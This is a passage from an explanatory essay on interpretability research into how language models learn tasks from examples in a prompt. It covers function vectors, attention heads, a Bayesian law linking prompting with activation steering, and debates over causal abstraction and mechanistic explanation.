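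The result is compatible with the 2022 experiments because Olsson and colleagues measured something different, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In Lipton's terms, the two groups were explaining different contrasts. Induction heads help explain why a model predicts late tokens better than early ones, but in larger models they seem to explain little about why it writes "slow" rather than another word.

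Induction heads may play a larger part in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before there were function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps a model develop the more complex function vector mechanism.

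The removal results also leave room for redundancy, because backup heads may make up for disabled induction heads.

### What writes the vector

Knowing which heads' outputs make up the function vector still leaves open how the examples determine those outputs. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea directly. They blocked attention so that the last position could draw on only one example and the question, and recorded the function vector that resulted. They did this for each example in turn and then fitted

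function vector ≈ w₁ × vector from example 1 + w₂ × vector from example 2 + …

All prompts in a batch shared the same weights. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the fitted vector and the real one was at least 0.925. Adding the fitted vector to a prompt without examples recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

Some of this follows from the way attention works. A head's output is a weighted average of values, so it can always be split into one part for each example. If a head puts 0.5 of its attention on "cold" and 0.3 on "small", its output contains 0.5 times the value at "cold" and 0.3 times the value at "small". But this did not guarantee that one set of weights would work for many prompts, or that the vector from an example on its own would so closely match its contribution when other examples are present.

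The weights depend partly on position, with later examples usually getting more weight, but they can also depend on content. In a list that shows how to capitalise words, "tree: Tree" makes the task clear, but "Rome: Rome" could equally be an example of copying. Wang and colleagues found that function vector heads attend more to the clear examples. When they replaced the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from clear examples in other prompts, the preference disappeared, so the keys already differ before these heads act.

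The preference is stronger when each example can take in information from the ones before it. Wang and colleagues ran the model with and without this flow of information, then combined the queries and keys from one run with the values from the other. The queries and keys improved the function vector most consistently. Information from earlier examples therefore helps mainly by changing where the heads attend, while its effect through the values, which determine what the heads copy, varied more from task to task.

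Lee and colleagues did not identify any component that moves activations along their non-toxic direction. For function vectors, researchers can say which heads write the vector, which positions those heads take it from, and why one example has more influence than another.

A head that attends to "cold" can pass on "the answer is an opposite" only if the activation at "cold" already reflects the word's relation to "hot". Some earlier component has to compare the two words, and these experiments do not identify it. Wang and colleagues use "contextualization" for the flow of information between examples. The term specifies which positions exchange information, but not what the model computes from it.

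### What reads the vector

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examines the components that come after the function vector. The task was to continue a pattern of unrelated words. Under one rule the third word repeats the first (ABA), and under the other it repeats the second (ABB). The meanings of the words don't help with the task.

Yang and colleagues had traced this task to three groups of heads. Abstraction heads turn words into variables such as "first item", symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads fetch the matching word. Wessel took the function vector for each rule from Gemma 2 2B, added it to prompts without examples, and then disabled one group of heads at a time.

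| Condition | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, 7 symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, 9 retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 29% |

The vector can apparently replace the symbolic induction heads, completely for ABB and partly for ABA, but it has little effect without the retrieval heads. Wessel concludes that the retrieval heads read the vector. A random vector of the same length left ABA accuracy at 0.5 per cent, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

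However, the vector was 25 times its natural length, so it may exaggerate the effect the heads' outputs have in an ordinary run. In a different experiment, Wessel used natural values, copying the outputs of the symbolic induction and retrieval heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with none. Accuracy rose from 1 to 56 per cent for ABA and from 8 to 73 per cent for ABB. Given the same two-word prompt, the model produced the first word when the copied outputs came from ABA examples and the second when they came from ABB examples. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs gave 18 per cent accuracy for ABA, so copying in the finished answer does not explain most of the effect.

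In the experiment with disabled heads, accuracy could fall even if the retrieval heads never responded to the function vector, because any answer that repeats a word from the prompt may need those heads, whichever rule the model is following. To test whether the heads use the vector, researchers could add it only to the input from which they compute their queries, leaving every other component's input unchanged. If the heads do use it, accuracy should still rise.

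Even a clear result for these patterns would not explain how the model produces "slow", because the retrieval heads fetch words from the prompt and "slow" is not in it. The components that read the antonym vector must do something else, such as combine it with what the model has learned about the word "fast".

### Between the vector and the answer

A function vector works best many layers before the answer becomes detectable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measured this gap with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to see which words score highest. In an instruction-trained Llama model, vectors for naming capitals worked best at about layer 5 on average, but the lens could not detect the capital until layer 30. For past tenses, the corresponding layers were about 14 and 24.

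This is consistent with the vector carrying the task rather than the answer. Similarly, Todd and colleagues found in 2023 that their vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, where little computation remains. But the logit lens can detect an answer only once it is in the form the output matrix uses. The capital could be present much earlier in another form, so a gap of 25 layers need not mean that the model takes 25 layers to find it.

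Todd and colleagues wrote that a function vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure". By Craver's standard, "triggers" is a filler term for everything that happens in these layers. Hendel and colleagues acknowledged the same gap, saying that they did not explain how the model forms or uses a task vector. For simple tasks, researchers have since explained much of how the model forms the vector, but how it uses the vector to get from "fast" to "slow" is still largely unknown.

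### Whether one vector carries the task

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested where in a prompt the task vector exists. The researchers gave three Gemma 3 models prompts in the form "Q: true A: false" and recorded activations at the tokens that every example shares, such as "Q", "A" and the colons. A simple decoder could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at any one of these tokens. But when the researchers copied the activations to the same token in a prompt without examples, only those from the colon just before the answer reliably restored performance on the task. For most tasks, the others had almost no effect.

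A researcher with only the decoder would have concluded that the model represents the task throughout the prompt. In Che and Li's terms, the decoder's results would be evidence of association at every token, but nearly all the evidence of sufficiency is at one token. However, an activation from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task when Li and colleagues moved it to the last colon, so some of the information at other tokens seems usable, but only in the right place.

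A single vector was also not enough for some tasks. In two of the 14 simple tasks, the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. It became much better with more examples, but a vector taken after 32 examples restored less than half of its accuracy. When a prompt called for a different task on each of several words, the model produced the first answer with the vector but usually failed on the rest. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas before those answers, but inserting them there did not fully restore performance.

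Li and colleagues suggest that the model spreads information about such tasks over several positions. They edited a single layer at a single token each time, so editing several layers together might succeed where their method failed. For now, it is reasonable to say that the examples produce a task vector for one-word tasks such as antonyms, but not for in-context learning in general.

### Instructions compared with examples

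The prompt "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt" should lead to the same answer as a list of countries and their capitals followed by "Egypt". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two prompts work through the same attention heads. Davidson and colleagues adapted the method of Todd and colleagues to instructions. Since an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they compared it with unrelated text, strings of tokens that were about equally probable under the model, and instructions for other tasks.

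The function vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. But most of the top 20 heads for instructions were not among the top 20 for examples. The two lists shared seven heads in the two Llama 3.2 3B models and only four in the two Llama 3.1 8B models.

Four shared heads is still far more than chance would produce. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average. Davidson and colleagues also found that the influence of instructions was spread more thinly over many heads. A list of the top 20 therefore captures less of the mechanism for instructions than for examples, and the true overlap could be larger than the lists show.

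Function vectors usually worked better when Davidson and colleagues combined instruction heads with activations from examples than when they combined example heads with activations from instructions, so the two sets of heads were not interchangeable. In most models, adding both the instruction vector and the example vector also worked better than adding either alone, which could mean that they carry different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

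Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out a shared representation that their method misses. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) describes a second set of heads, in much the same layers as the function vector heads, and calls their outputs concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues leave open two possibilities. These heads might detect the task while the function vector heads carry it out, or they might be a backup that plays no part in ordinary runs, which would explain why the usual causal tests do not select them.

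An explanation of how examples produce "slow" may therefore not apply to the instruction "Give the opposite", even if both produce the same answer. It would be even riskier to assume that Lee and colleagues' instruction to detoxify a text works through the attention heads that researchers have found using lists of word pairs.

### Heads, features or neurons

Most of this research treats attention heads as the parts of the mechanism. The architecture defines them, so everyone who examines the same model finds the same heads, and the equations specify what a head can do. This avoids some of the arbitrariness in Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons. But one head need not correspond to one function. Todd and colleagues kept 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B because the larger model has more heads, not because they found a natural break in the scores. "The function vector heads" are the highest-scoring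 heads, and each may also do other things.

Others prefer learned features, such as the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers have to posit the variables that matter in a network and look for evidence of them, as physicists did with subatomic particles, because these variables are generally not its neurons or weights. They also propose testing whether the intermediate values an explanation predicts closely match the model's activations at each layer. The account of how a model gets from "fast" to "slow" cannot yet pass this demanding test, because it predicts nothing definite for the layers between the vector and the answer.

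Unlike a model's heads, its learned features can differ from one dictionary to another, depending on the random starting point of training and on choices such as dictionary size. One of Craver's tests for a real part is that independent methods can detect it, so a feature that appears in only one dictionary would be a weak candidate, even with a convincing label.

Neurons, like heads, are built into the trained model. Each is one of the hidden numbers in a feed-forward block. The block applies its damping function to each number separately, so neurons are not arbitrary axes in the way directions in the residual stream can be. Researchers turned to learned features largely because many neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

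In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that some descriptions in terms of neurons can be interpreted. They found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

A neuron that responds to a mixture of inputs could still help explain a single reply. It might help represent one concept in a recipe and another in a legal text. If it rarely did both at once, its role in any one text would be fairly clear, but a general explanation would still have to cover both roles.

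Neurons could help most in explaining the step from the function vector to "slow". Attention heads move the task to the last position, but feed-forward blocks also process it there, and neurons are the natural units for describing that processing. Researchers could look for neurons that become active only when "fast" and the antonym vector are both present. They could then set those neurons to the values they have without the vector and see whether "slow" becomes less likely.

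## Many examples in the prompt: a law that predicts the effect

A few word pairs are enough to get a language model to complete "fast:" with "slow", but some tasks take dozens of examples. Suppose a prompt lists sentences of financial news with scrambled labels, so that good news might be labeled "Negative". The model at first gives new sentences their ordinary labels, then switches to the scrambled ones after enough examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for when this kind of switch happens and how steering moves it. The formula fits very well and has no terms for attention heads, features or neurons.

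### Examples as evidence

The formula comes from Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. Take two hypotheses, that the scrambled rule applies and that it doesn't. The odds are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second, and with logarithms the rule becomes a sum:

log-odds after the examples = log-odds before them + evidence

The evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the examples are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Bigelow and colleagues start by assuming that every example that breaks a hypothesis counts equally against it. Since all the examples in their prompts follow the new rule, the evidence should grow in proportion to the number of examples, N.

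Real models gain less from each further example, however. Earlier researchers had found that prediction errors shrink as a power of the length of the context, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example contribute A ÷ n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up these contributions gives approximately

evidence = γ × N^(1−α), where γ = A ÷ (1 − α)

For steering, they assume that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the entries of an activation, with the weights lined up with the steering direction. Adding m times that direction then changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, a × m, whatever the prompt contains. Because this amount does not depend on the examples, they treat steering as a change in the prior odds, the odds before any evidence. If b is the prior log-odds without steering, the whole law is

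log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

probability of following the new rule = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−log-odds))

The odds are even when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

N* = (−(a × m + b) ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1−α))

Suppose the prior log-odds are −4 and the evidence adds the square root of the number of examples. The odds are then even at 16 examples, because √16 = 4. Steering that adds 2 raises the prior log-odds to −2, so 4 examples are enough for even odds.

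| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 98% | 99.8% |

The same push adds 10 percentage points with no examples, 38 with 16 examples and less than 2 with 64.

### How close the fit is

Most of the tests used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Each example in the prompt gives the answer of a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues used five such personas and measured the probability that the model gave the persona's answer, which was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half.

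For each model and persona, they combined 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, with 29 steering strengths. They averaged the probability over 100 random sequences of examples for each of the 725 combinations, then fitted a, b, γ and α to these averages. To test the fit, they left out three neighbouring steering strengths at a time (two in one case), fitted the law to the rest and predicted the missing averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 across the five personas.

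| Model and task | Correlation for held-out averages | Correlation for the crossover point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits it already tends to show | 0.87 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, relabelled sentiment | 0.96 | |

The last row is the financial news task, which has three labels rather than a yes-or-no choice. The model needed many more examples for this task than for the personas. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for scrambled and ordinary labels.

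These figures are impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but the test is easier than it sounds. Each missing steering strength usually had close neighbours in the fitting data, which covered every number of examples, so the law mostly had to fill gaps. Fitting it to prompts with up to 32 examples and predicting the result for 128 would be a harder test. Correlation also misses some errors, since predictions that were all 10 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the results. Predicting the crossover point is more demanding because a curve can have the right shape and still cross 50 per cent in the wrong place.

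The law also holds only for moderate steering. When steering is strong enough in either direction, the probability of the in-character answer drifts towards 50 per cent, even after many examples, whereas the formula predicts that it will approach 0 or 100. Bigelow and colleagues tested 33 steering strengths but fitted the law to 29, which is consistent with leaving out the four most extreme. In another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

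### What the law explains

The law puts prompting and steering on the same scale, so researchers can calculate how many examples a given amount of steering replaces. In the worked example, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds replaces 12 of the 16 examples. If the prior log-odds were −6, the same steering would lower the crossover from 36 examples to 16, replacing 20.

The law also accounts for sudden changes. A user who adds examples one by one may see almost no change, then a rapid switch, then almost no change again. According to the law, each example adds slightly less evidence than the one before. The switch is rapid because a given change in log-odds changes the probability most when the odds are nearly even, so it need not mean that a new process has started.

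We can also use the law to answer the what-if questions that Woodward considers the mark of an explanation. It gives the probability that the model would have followed the scrambled rule with 9 examples instead of 16, or with a weaker push. Researchers set both quantities, so the law describes causes of the output, not just correlates.

Conclusions from the law about the inside of the model are less secure. Part of the S-shaped curve would appear in any language model, because the softmax formula turns a difference between two logits into a probability along exactly this curve. It is more informative that examples and steering add up without affecting each other's contribution, but this doesn't show that they act through a common quantity. The final activation is a sum, so the examples might raise the logit of the right answer through one set of components while steering raises it through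 another. Similarly, Tsui found that a steering vector and the word "Wait" both improved self-correction but moved activations in largely different directions.

The simplest version of this alternative, in which steering only raises the logit of "Yes", is wrong because that would help on half the statements and hurt on the other half. Later layers must combine the effect of steering with the statement, which makes it more plausible that steering changes a general quantity like "how far to follow the persona". Even so, the law does not require the model to compute anything that should be called a "prior" or "evidence". Steering worth +2 could be treated as a fixed amount of extra evidence rather than a change in the prior, and every prediction would stay the same.

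### A sketch of a mechanism, or a different kind of explanation

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler abilities without saying which parts of the brain carry them out. Philosophers call this functional analysis. The Bayesian law is a small example, with three steps: start from a preference, add up the evidence, and turn the total into an answer.

In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that functional analyses are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms. Piccinini's summary, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, says that a functional analysis leaves out some structural aspects of a mechanism and becomes a full mechanistic explanation once they are filled in. For the Bayesian law, the missing aspects would include where the model keeps the running total and which components add to it. The heads that write function vectors are obvious candidates for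 those components. Until researchers find out, "accumulates" in "the model accumulates evidence" is a filler term, which names an activity without explaining how the model carries it out.

A reader of Piccinini's summary replied that some analyses predict too well to dismiss as mere descriptions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for instance, predicted with about 90 per cent accuracy how people would work through puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The reader doubted that such accuracy on so complicated a task was an accident.

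Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends Piccinini and Craver but limits their claim to explanations of single events that involve no contrast. She grants that it fails for general patterns and for questions of the form "why this rather than that?". One of her examples, taken from Lawrence Shapiro, is a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Participants saw a list of numbers and then had to say whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long either way. If they had stopped at a match, they would have checked an average of 3.5 numbers in a list of six when the test number was there, and all six when it wasn't. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time. This explains why the two times were equal rather than different without referring to the brain.

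On Rumana's view, the Bayesian law could explain a prompting effect without naming any parts, since the effect is a contrast too and the law describes a general pattern in averages. But Sternberg's explanation is informative because it rules out another way of doing the task that predicts different times. The Bayesian law does not yet rule out alternatives in this way, because a model with one running total and a model with two separate pathways would produce the same curves.

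Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, makes a stronger case for explanation without mapped parts. He discusses three psychological models whose components may not correspond to particular parts of the brain. ALCOVE, for example, sorts a new object into a category by comparing it with remembered examples, and "attentional gates" determine how much each property counts. These gates need not have a location in the brain. JIM, a model of object recognition, includes links that carry signals at infinite speed. Its makers knew that this was false, but they needed a way to make distant units fire together, and brain regions do synchronise their activity somehow.

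Weiskopf argues that these models still explain, because they let people control a system and answer questions about what would happen under other conditions. His attentional gates also pass Craver's tests for real parts, much as Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons do. For instance, researchers can manipulate the gates by rewarding people for sorting objects correctly or by distracting them. In *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Povich replies that all three models are mechanism sketches, and supports this with research that combines such models with brain scans.

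Even if Weiskopf is right, the Bayesian law falls short of his examples in two ways. His examples are models with separate stages, so researchers can damage one stage in a simulation and predict which errors will follow. The law has only a sum, and researchers can't use it to predict what happens if a particular attention head stops working. Weiskopf also reports that one of the three models, SUSTAIN, could match human behaviour in many tasks with a single set of parameter values, whereas Bigelow and colleagues fitted new values for each model and task. If γ and α were the same across tasks in one model, with only the prior changing, we would have better reason to think that the law describes one process.

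### Swapping the log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model might implement the updating they describe. Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and earlier papers, is one way to connect the law to the model's activations. The theory relates a network's many small variables to a simpler account with a few large ones. The simpler account holds if changing one of its variables has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change inside the network.

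The usual test is a swap like Che and Li's installation, except that researchers use the simpler account to predict the result of every swap. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The variable in the Bayesian law is the log-odds. The activation's projection on the steering direction is a natural candidate for the part of the model that carries it, measured at the last token before the answer in layer 12, where steering Llama 3.1 8B worked best. Suppose Llama's log-odds are 2 with 36 examples and −2 with 4, as in the worked example. If the projection does carry the log-odds, copying it from the 36-example prompt into the 4-example prompt should raise the probability of a scrambled label from 12 to 88 per cent, and the reverse swap should lower it from 88 to 12.

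The two prompts should end in different sentences, say one with good news and one with bad. After the swap, the model should give the scrambled label for the sentence in its own prompt. If it gives the label for the other sentence, the swap has carried over an answer rather than the log-odds.

If the probability rose only to 30 per cent, the log-odds would have moved from −2 to −0.85, 29 per cent of the way to 2, and the rest of the effect would have to take another route. For instance, later attention heads might take information directly from the examples, which have not changed. Interchange intervention accuracy might not distinguish a partial effect from a full one, because it measures only whether the model's top answer is the predicted one. A rise to 55 per cent could count as a success just as a rise to 88 per cent would.

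Another swap would test whether prompting and steering act on the same quantity. The log-odds are 0 both with 16 examples and no steering and with 4 examples and steering worth +2. If prompting and steering do act on the same quantity, copying the projection from either run into a prompt with no examples should give a probability of 50 per cent. If they work through separate pathways, the value from the steered run should have a much larger effect than the value from the run with 16 examples.

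One result suggests that a single fixed direction may not be enough. Bigelow and colleagues recalculated one persona's steering vector with examples in the prompt. The cosine between the new and original vectors fell sharply after the first example, and at equal length the new vectors had less effect on behaviour. They call this counter-intuitive and have no explanation for it. If the relevant direction changes as examples accumulate, the swap along the original direction would fail even if the model does keep a running total.

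### When any algorithm can be made to fit

If the first candidate fails, researchers can search for a better one. They train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to carry the variable. They swap those numbers between two runs, convert the result back into an activation and let the model continue. Training adjusts the map until the outputs match the predictions. Most researchers allow only rotations of the axes, so they assume that the variable lies along straight directions in activation space.

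The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without it, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some alignment map matches the two. The main assumptions are that, in every layer, different inputs always produce different activations and some activation leads to each possible output. Both seem approximately true of language models.

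This result is possible because a flexible enough map can do the computation that researchers wanted to find in the network. Every input produces a different activation, so the activation identifies the whole prompt. The map can recover the prompt from the activation, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps for networks that could not do the task, which is more worrying than the theorem. As in Makelov and colleagues' work, the task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Their algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks one. Only the larger Pythia models they tested, with 160 and 410 million weights, had learned the task. With flexible maps, the algorithm matched even models whose weights were still random, with an interchange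 intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to judge whether the inputs were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With rotations, the match became worse in the third layer, so the network seemed to represent the equality of each pair only in earlier layers. With flexible maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

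Weiskopf had considered a similar objection to psychological models, that a strange enough mapping could make any model fit the brain. He replied that behaviour and other well-supported theories already rule out many models. That is a fair defence of his models, but it doesn't solve the problem here, because researchers are comparing algorithms that predict the same behaviour. The swaps were supposed to show which one the network uses.

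Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But in their experiments, maps for random networks still succeeded on inputs kept out of training, so an ordinary held-out test is not enough to rule out such maps.

Another reply is to keep the restriction to straight directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was known to realise a causal variable non-linearly, which suggests that the restriction excludes little. Sutter and colleagues disagree, citing several studies in which models seem to encode concepts non-linearly. The restriction also doesn't prevent every misleading result. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps more flexible than rotations can connect causally unrelated features and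 make them imitate a variable. In one case, such a map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

A third option is to treat the complexity of the map as part of the result. In the 410-million-weight model, rotations matched almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, whereas the most flexible maps matched at every stage of training. A good match is therefore evidence about what the network learned if the map is simple and the same kind of map matches poorly when trained on random weights, but not if the map is very flexible. Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled rule for deciding when a map is too flexible, and that researchers who trained decoders on activations had the same argument years earlier without settling it.

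The swap along the steering direction avoids most of this trouble, because researchers compute the direction before they make any swap and don't train it to make the swaps succeed. If the probabilities then moved as the law predicts, that would be good evidence that the projection carries the log-odds. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that two accounts can agree under every corresponding intervention without showing where in the network each high-level variable lies. To show that, researchers also have to assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

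### Judging an account by its uses

Many interpretability researchers would ask what the law is good for before asking whether it describes a mechanism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure progress on proxy tasks that give clear feedback. They advise trying simple methods such as prompting and steering first, and more complicated ones only if those fail. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic research on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

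The Bayesian law does well by this standard. Someone who wants a model to use unusual labels can estimate from a limited set of trials how many examples to include, or how much steering would allow a shorter prompt. Neither estimate requires knowing which attention heads are involved. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that researchers who try to improve both understanding and a performance measure end up pursuing only the measure.

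Joshi and colleagues give a more specific answer: success on a proxy task need not carry over to other settings. For example, someone who had tested the law only with moderate steering would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been badly wrong about strong steering. Bigelow and colleagues found the limit by trying stronger steering. An account of what the later layers do with the steered activation might have predicted where the limit lies, and could predict it for a model that nobody has tested yet. But a user who stays within the tested range may need only the law.

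Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, give another reason to study behaviour. They distinguish prompt engineering, which looks for whatever wording works best, from prompt science, which varies prompts systematically to test claims about a model. They describe changing a prompt as a causal intervention, like editing an activation, but through the interface the model was trained to use. They also argue that prompting has revealed abilities nobody knew to look for, while research on model internals has mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. One of their examples is that researchers noticed models copying text before anyone described induction heads.

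Prompts can also reveal something about how a model does a task. Holtzman and Tan cite a study of simple ciphers that replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model could use shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with other shifts. This is hard to explain if the model uses a general procedure for shifting letters. The researchers did not need to look at the model's activations to discover it.

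Researchers could test the Bayesian law in the same way. All the examples in a prompt followed one rule, so the experiments did not test conflicting evidence. The general form of the equation covers this case by subtracting the number of examples that break the new rule from the number that follow it, then multiplying the difference by γ ÷ N^α. In the worked example, 25 scrambled labels give log-odds of −4 + 5 = 1 and a probability of 73 per cent. If 5 of the 25 have ordinary labels, the log-odds are −4 + (20 − 5) ÷ 5 = −1, and the predicted probability falls to 27 per cent.

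The order of the examples doesn't affect this calculation. But Wang and colleagues found that the heads that write function vectors usually give later examples more weight, so the probability may fall further if the 5 ordinary labels come last. Testing both orders would take only a few prompts. If the results differed, the law would need a term for position, and the attention weights of those heads might help estimate its size.
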